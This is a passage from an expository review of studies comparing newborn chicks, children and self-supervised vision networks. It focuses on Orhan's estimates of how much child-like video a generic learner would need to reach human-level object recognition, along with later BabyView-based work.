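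This is the best evidence for core knowledge in the studies described here, even though the unnatural world had only four chicks. The chicks may have used a simpler rule, such as going to the place where the object was last visible. That rule doesn't explain the harder version of the first experiment, in which the object was last visible in the middle, but the chicks might have followed whichever screen had moved. Even a simple rule, though, must have been firmly built in to survive thousands of counterexamples.

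The chicks' knowledge did depend on some experience. Wood and colleagues cite earlier research in which chicks were worse at finding hidden objects if they had grown up with objects that visibly jumped from place to place. Recognition also depends on experience. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024), chicks recognised objects that had surfaces, but not line drawings of the same objects.

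Wood and colleagues offer an explanation that complicates the dispute. Before an animal first opens its eyes, waves of activity sweep across its retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Brains also have a general learning rule that strengthens connections between neurons that fire at nearly the same time. Together, the waves and this rule could lead a newborn to expect objects to persist, without any gene for objects. That expectation would not count as innate under Marcus's 2018 definition, which requires that something be acquired independently of learning, but it would under his 2022 description of biological development independent of specific experience. In principle, researchers could train a generic network on simulated waves before showing it any video.

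Wood's laboratory has also trained networks on simulations of the chicks' visual input. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) builds on an experiment in which chicks spent a week with one object, seen only from a limited range of angles. The chicks could then tell it from an unfamiliar object at eleven new ranges of angles. The researchers rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera through it and collected 80,000 images for each version of the chamber. This amounted to a little over two hours of video, which was repeated 100 times during training. The training method made the features of each image similar to those of the images just after it.

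All of these transformers did at least as well as the chicks, although the smallest did worse than the others. Convolutional networks did better still, probably because of their extra spatial bias, but that bias is also general. The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers tested the transformers by training a linear classifier on labelled images of both objects, and the chicks had no such help. A transformer still scored above chance with a method that used no labels. The transformers also learned from images in a fixed order, whereas a chick chooses where to go and what to look at.

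Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, compared chicks and networks by viewing angle as well as by overall accuracy. Networks that learned from the order of the images tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks. This is better evidence that the two work alike than equal overall scores would be, because learners that work differently can reach the same score.

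So a generic learner can account for how chicks recognise an object from new angles, but their behaviour in the unnatural world is harder to explain. A generic network raised there would presumably learn to expect the object behind the opposite screen, since that is what always happened, but the chicks did not learn to expect it there.

### Learnable and learned

Orhan's headcam results are existence proofs, so children could still have an innate system for objects. But the results weaken the argument that some knowledge must be innate because experience couldn't supply it. Marcus cites an argument of this kind from Spelke, who found it difficult to see how associative learning could produce abstractions such as objects, sets and places. Orhan's networks are a partial answer for categories of objects.

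But evolution may build in things that an animal could have learned. Marcus's example is a baby ibex on the side of a cliff. It could perhaps learn to climb by trial and error, but the errors might kill it. Human infants face fewer such dangers and have years of care, so the argument applies less strongly to them. Even so, it means that showing something can be learned from a child's experience does not show that children learn it that way.

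Some neuroscientists argue more broadly that much of animal behavior comes from brain wiring shaped by evolution and encoded in the genome, and that clever learning algorithms explain less of it than AI researchers assume. Orhan's networks started with random weights, so their training had to provide what a child gets from both evolution and experience. If the argument is right, a network might need more data than a child even if the two learn in similar ways. Researchers have begun to combine evolution and learning in simulated networks, but the evidence is still incomplete.

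The genome argument supports innate structure in general more than it supports core knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections. It has to encode more compact rules for wiring, and these could produce a specialized system for objects or just a good general learner. Marcus objects to settling the dispute by calling evolution a form of learning, because "learning" would then cover everything on both sides. He is right that we would still need to explain what a newborn inherits.

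Finding out what children learn requires evidence about children, such as when an ability appears and whether it changes with unusual experience. The headcam recordings can't show the effect of unusual experience, because S, A and Y all grew up in homes where a ball that rolled behind the sofa was still there. A child born expecting this and a child who learned it would have behaved the same way.

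## How much child-like video a generic learner would need

Marcus argues that networks need far more data than children do, and Orhan has published evidence for and against this. In 2021 he estimated that existing methods would need between a million and a billion years of human-like video to match people on ImageNet. Two years later he estimated that 2.3 years could be enough. Both figures are extrapolations from networks that performed well below human level.

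### Extending a line to 90%

For the first estimate, Orhan combined 1,301 hours of video, or about 54 days. About half came from films and most of the rest from SAYCam. He included films because people watch them. He trained networks on all of the video and on continuous blocks containing 10%, 1% and 0.1% of it, using either temporal classification or DINO. He then fine-tuned each network on 13 labelled photographs per ImageNet category, plotted top-5 accuracy against the logarithm of the hours of video, and fitted a straight line. Two trained human annotators had made top-5 errors of 5.1% and 12.0%, so he took 90% accuracy as a lower bound for human level.

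With all the video, temporal classification reached 42.6% and DINO 43.7%. A straight line on this kind of plot means that every tenfold increase in video adds the same number of percentage points, b. If h hours of video give an accuracy of A, the amount needed for 90% is

H = h × 10^((90 − A)/b).

For temporal classification, b is about 7.0 points per tenfold increase in video. Gaining the remaining 47 or so points would take 6.8 tenfold increases, which turns 54 days into roughly 0.9 million years. For DINO, b is about 4.6, so it would need ten tenfold increases, or about 1.4 billion years. Because b is in the exponent, small changes in it change these estimates enormously. Raising DINO's b by one point would make its estimate over 50 times smaller.

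DINO did better than temporal classification at every amount of video Orhan tried, but its lead shrank from almost nine points with 1.3 hours to one point with the full 1,301. DINO's line was therefore shallower, and its estimate of the video needed was about 1,500 times larger. A method can thus get a worse estimate because it does well on very little data.

The choice of test matters just as much. These are the estimated years of video, at 24 hours a day, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

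| Test | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 1% of labels | 0.9 million (0.2 to 6.7 million) | 1.4 billion (30 million to 300 billion) |
| Fine-tuning, 2% of labels | 6,400 (900 to 90,900) | 2.3 million (0.1 to 200 million) |
| Linear probe, all labels | 3.9 (1.5 to 13.6) | 1,000 (46.5 to 300,000) |

The two networks trained on all the video both scored about 67% with a linear probe, within half a point of each other, yet one estimate of the video needed is 3.9 years and the other is about 1,000 years.

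The estimate of 3.9 years is well within a childhood, but Orhan gave the probe little weight because it uses about a hundred times as many labels as the annotators had and has no clear human counterpart.

The estimates were higher still for recognising distorted, stylised and sketched pictures as well as people do. Temporal classification would need over 30 million years of video and DINO over a trillion. Orhan thought his mixture of films and several people's recordings was probably more varied than one person's experience, which would make all the estimates too low. He was less sure how assuming a straight-line trend affected them, because he expected diminishing returns near human level but thought accuracy might rise faster than the line before then.

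### Three explanations for the gap

On a conference poster about this work, *How much human-like visual experience do current SSL algorithms need* (SSL is self-supervised learning), Orhan listed three possibilities. Minor variations on current algorithms might be enough, networks might need a body and other senses, or they might need more substantive inductive biases. He called the first two empiricist and the third rationalist, which here means much the same as nativist.

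In the paper, he argued that empiricists who appeal to the other senses would have to show that those senses carry enough extra information to close the gap, and that rationalists would have to show that human-like biases improve the algorithms enough to close it. In his next paper, he considered a possibility missing from the poster, that the networks were too small and their images too coarse.

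### Larger networks and sharper images

For the 2023 study, Orhan used masked autoencoders and 4,971 hours of video. About three quarters came from adults' headcams and only a tenth from SAYCam, so the video was human-like but mostly not child-like. He defended the mixture by pointing out that equal amounts of adult and child headcam video had given similar results in his work with Lake. He trained 78 networks, varying the amount of video from half an hour to the full set, the number of weights from 22 million to 633 million, and the image size from 224 by 224 to 476 by 476 pixels. Then he fitted the formula

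accuracy = (αₙ log n + βₙ)(α_d log d + β_d)(αᵣ log r + βᵣ),

where n is the amount of video, d the number of weights, r the number of pixels, and the αs and βs are constants. Because the three terms multiply, extra video helps a large network with sharp images more than it helps a small one with coarse images. The first row below gives the accuracy of his best network and the other two give forecasts.

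| Video | Weights | Image size | Top-5 accuracy, 1% of labels | Top-5 accuracy, 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,971 hours (trained) | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| About 10,000 hours | 1.3 billion | 672 × 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| About 20,000 hours | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

The claim of roughly human accuracy depends on the 2% test, because the forecast falls short of 90% with the 13 examples per category that the annotators had. Twenty thousand hours is 2.3 years of continuous video, or about three and a half years of 16-hour days.

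The estimate is much lower than in 2021 because Orhan let the network and the images grow along with the data, not because he used a new training method. When he looked only at his smallest network with his smallest images, he again got estimates of one million to 100 million years.

In the appendix, Orhan fitted two other formulas and found the results "broadly consistent". One let each factor's effect curve, and the other summed the factors' separate and combined effects. In a shorter workshop version, *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition*, he adds that formulas without multiplication fit the data poorly. This is good evidence that the three factors reinforce each other, but weaker evidence for the forecast. None of the formulas is capped at 100%, and doubling all three factors once more would take the main one past that limit. The formulas are therefore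 least trustworthy near human level, where Orhan had said in 2021 that he expected diminishing returns.

To come close to human accuracy on distorted pictures, a network is forecast to need 14.2 years of video, 15.8 billion weights and images of 2,380 by 2,380 pixels. It would then score 70.6% with the extra labels, compared with the human average of 72.3%, but only 45.0% without them.

None of the later studies described here trained the 2.5-billion-weight network. In *HVM-1*, Orhan (2024) used the same 4,971 hours of video and a network of the same size, 633 million weights, but trained it on short clips. With 2% of the labels and images of 448 by 448 pixels, this network reached 77.3% on ImageNet, against 71.0% for a matching network trained on still frames. Orhan suggests that human-level recognition may be even easier to reach than he had forecast, though he notes that the two training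 set-ups differed in minor ways. The gain is substantial, but the network is still almost 13 points short of 90%.

In *HVM-1*'s tests with images of 224 by 224 pixels, a network trained on 1,330 hours of YouTube clips reached 76.1%, while one trained on human-like video reached 70.7% with almost four times the footage. The YouTube clips were much more varied. The HVM-1 networks also did better on action recognition than expected from trends in child S's video, and Orhan thinks variety may be the reason there too. If so, 20,000 hours of video from one child would probably help a network less than the 20,000 hours in his forecast.

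### Larger collections of children's video

With BabyView, researchers could repeat the 2021 exercise using mostly children's own video. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) describe its first release, 868 hours from 31 families, in *The BabyView dataset*. They trained DINOv2, a later version of DINO, on increasing amounts of BabyView and SAYCam video combined, then tested the frozen networks. Extending the trend, they estimated that matching people on ImageNet would take more than ten million hours of video, or over 1,100 years. In the last step, adding 424 hours of BabyView left top-1 accuracy on the linear probe at 53.3%. Sharper video didn't help either. A network trained on 430 hours of BabyView scored 52.2%, and one trained on a similar amount of the blurrier SAYCam scored 52.5%.

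Long and colleagues describe their estimate as somewhat lower than Orhan's 2021 estimate and higher than his 2023 one. The fairest comparison is with his linear-probe estimate for DINO, about 1,000 years, and the two agree surprisingly well. But they kept network size fixed, so they didn't test whether larger networks would make better use of the video.

Other recent work suggests that the content of the video matters at least as much as its length. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv2 on similar numbers of images from different sources and combined several object recognition tests into one score. Models trained on BabyView scored 50.9, compared with 53.0 for adult headcam video, 55.1 for instructional videos and 66.4 for a collection of web photographs. Robotics researchers have had steadier gains from more video. In *HumanScale* (2026), the error in predicting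 a robot's actions kept falling as first-person human video increased from 100 to 5,000 hours. The researchers had chosen the footage to cover many objects, skills and places, whereas a child at home sees many of the same things every day.

Lin and colleagues also tested a version of Orhan's second explanation by training networks on the speech in the recordings as well as the images. This generally made object recognition worse. On a test of word and sentence meanings, the two networks trained on BabyView scored 50.5% and 53.6%, where chance is 50%. Adding other senses, or combining speech and images differently, might still help.

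In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how word learning improves with much more data, up to 2,441 hours from 48 children. They froze a vision network, trained the program to link its features to words, and used the same kind of four-picture test as Vong and colleagues. With a large vision network trained on 1.7 billion internet images, accuracy reached 81.6%. Accuracy was far lower at every amount of data with vision networks trained on BabyView, although their features could sort the clean test pictures almost perfectly. Those features apparently worked less well on the cluttered home video from which the program had to learn the words.

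Training on just the utterances that clearly referred to something visible, about a tenth of the total, raised the best score to 88.8% without more hours of video. A child who can tell what an adult is talking about might get a similar benefit by paying attention at the right moments.

Frank and colleagues then compared the networks' progress with children's, assuming 4,000 waking hours a year. At their first birthday, children know few of the test words, even though they have already had more hours of experience than the networks. During the second year, they improve much faster than the networks. Frank and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including better memory, attention and social understanding. If learning speeds up like this, no single number of hours can describe how a child's efficiency differs from a network's, because a network can be ahead at one year and far behind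 at two.

The best recent support for Orhan's first explanation, that minor variations on current algorithms may be enough, comes from abilities other than naming objects. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pairs of BabyView frames less than half a second apart. The network received the whole first frame and a tenth of the second frame, and had to predict the rest. To find an object, the researchers shifted a small patch of the image and checked which other parts the network predicted would move with it.

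After training on 868 hours of video, the network outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on human-drawn outlines, and it judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. It did about as well on most tasks after training on 132 hours from one child, even when it saw the video only once, roughly in order of the child's age. Hiding equal shares of both frames, a fairly small change to the training task, made the network perform much worse.

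Aw and colleagues describe their system as a form of "architectural nativism". The network learns about the world from video, but the researchers supply the procedures for extracting depth, motion and objects. The procedure for objects assumes that parts that move together belong together, which is a strong but compact inductive bias. The study therefore only partly supports Orhan's first explanation. It did not test named categories, so it does not change the ImageNet estimates.

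### Comparing a person's data with a network's

Even the amount of data a person has had is hard to measure. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) tested children and adults on noisy and distorted pictures. Relative to their accuracy on clear pictures, children of four to six were already about as robust as adults. To compare the children with networks trained on photographs, the researchers had to decide how many images a child has seen. They could count a new image every minute or each time the eyes settle on something. At that age the eyes do so about 2.6 times a second, so the second method gives a total about 150 times larger. For networks, they could count either the distinct images or every repetition during training.

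People did better than the networks under most of these choices. Even when the researchers counted every pause of the eyes as an image, the network that came closest to teenagers had used about ten times as many images as they had. But under one way of counting, a network trained on 14 million distinct images matched children of six or seven in both robustness and amount of data.

Orhan also raises the problem of the learner's size. He estimates that the visual parts of the brain have about 100 trillion connections, over 150,000 times the number of weights in his largest network. If larger learners need less data, then needing more data doesn't prove that a small network learns by a worse method. Sceptics reply that, under a standard scaling formula for language models, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data. That formula adds the effects of size and data,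 whereas Orhan's multiplies them, so the disagreement is partly about which kind of formula holds for vision. A connection in the brain also may not be equivalent to a weight in a network.

Trained adults set the 90% standard on ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog, and Long and colleagues point out that toddlers can't recognise all of its categories. A fairer allowance would be the video a person would see in the 10 to 20 years it takes to grow up, which is 40,000 to 80,000 waking hours at Frank and colleagues' rate. If Orhan's 2023 forecast were two to four times too low, the video needed would still fit within that allowance, but the ten million hours estimated from BabyView would not.
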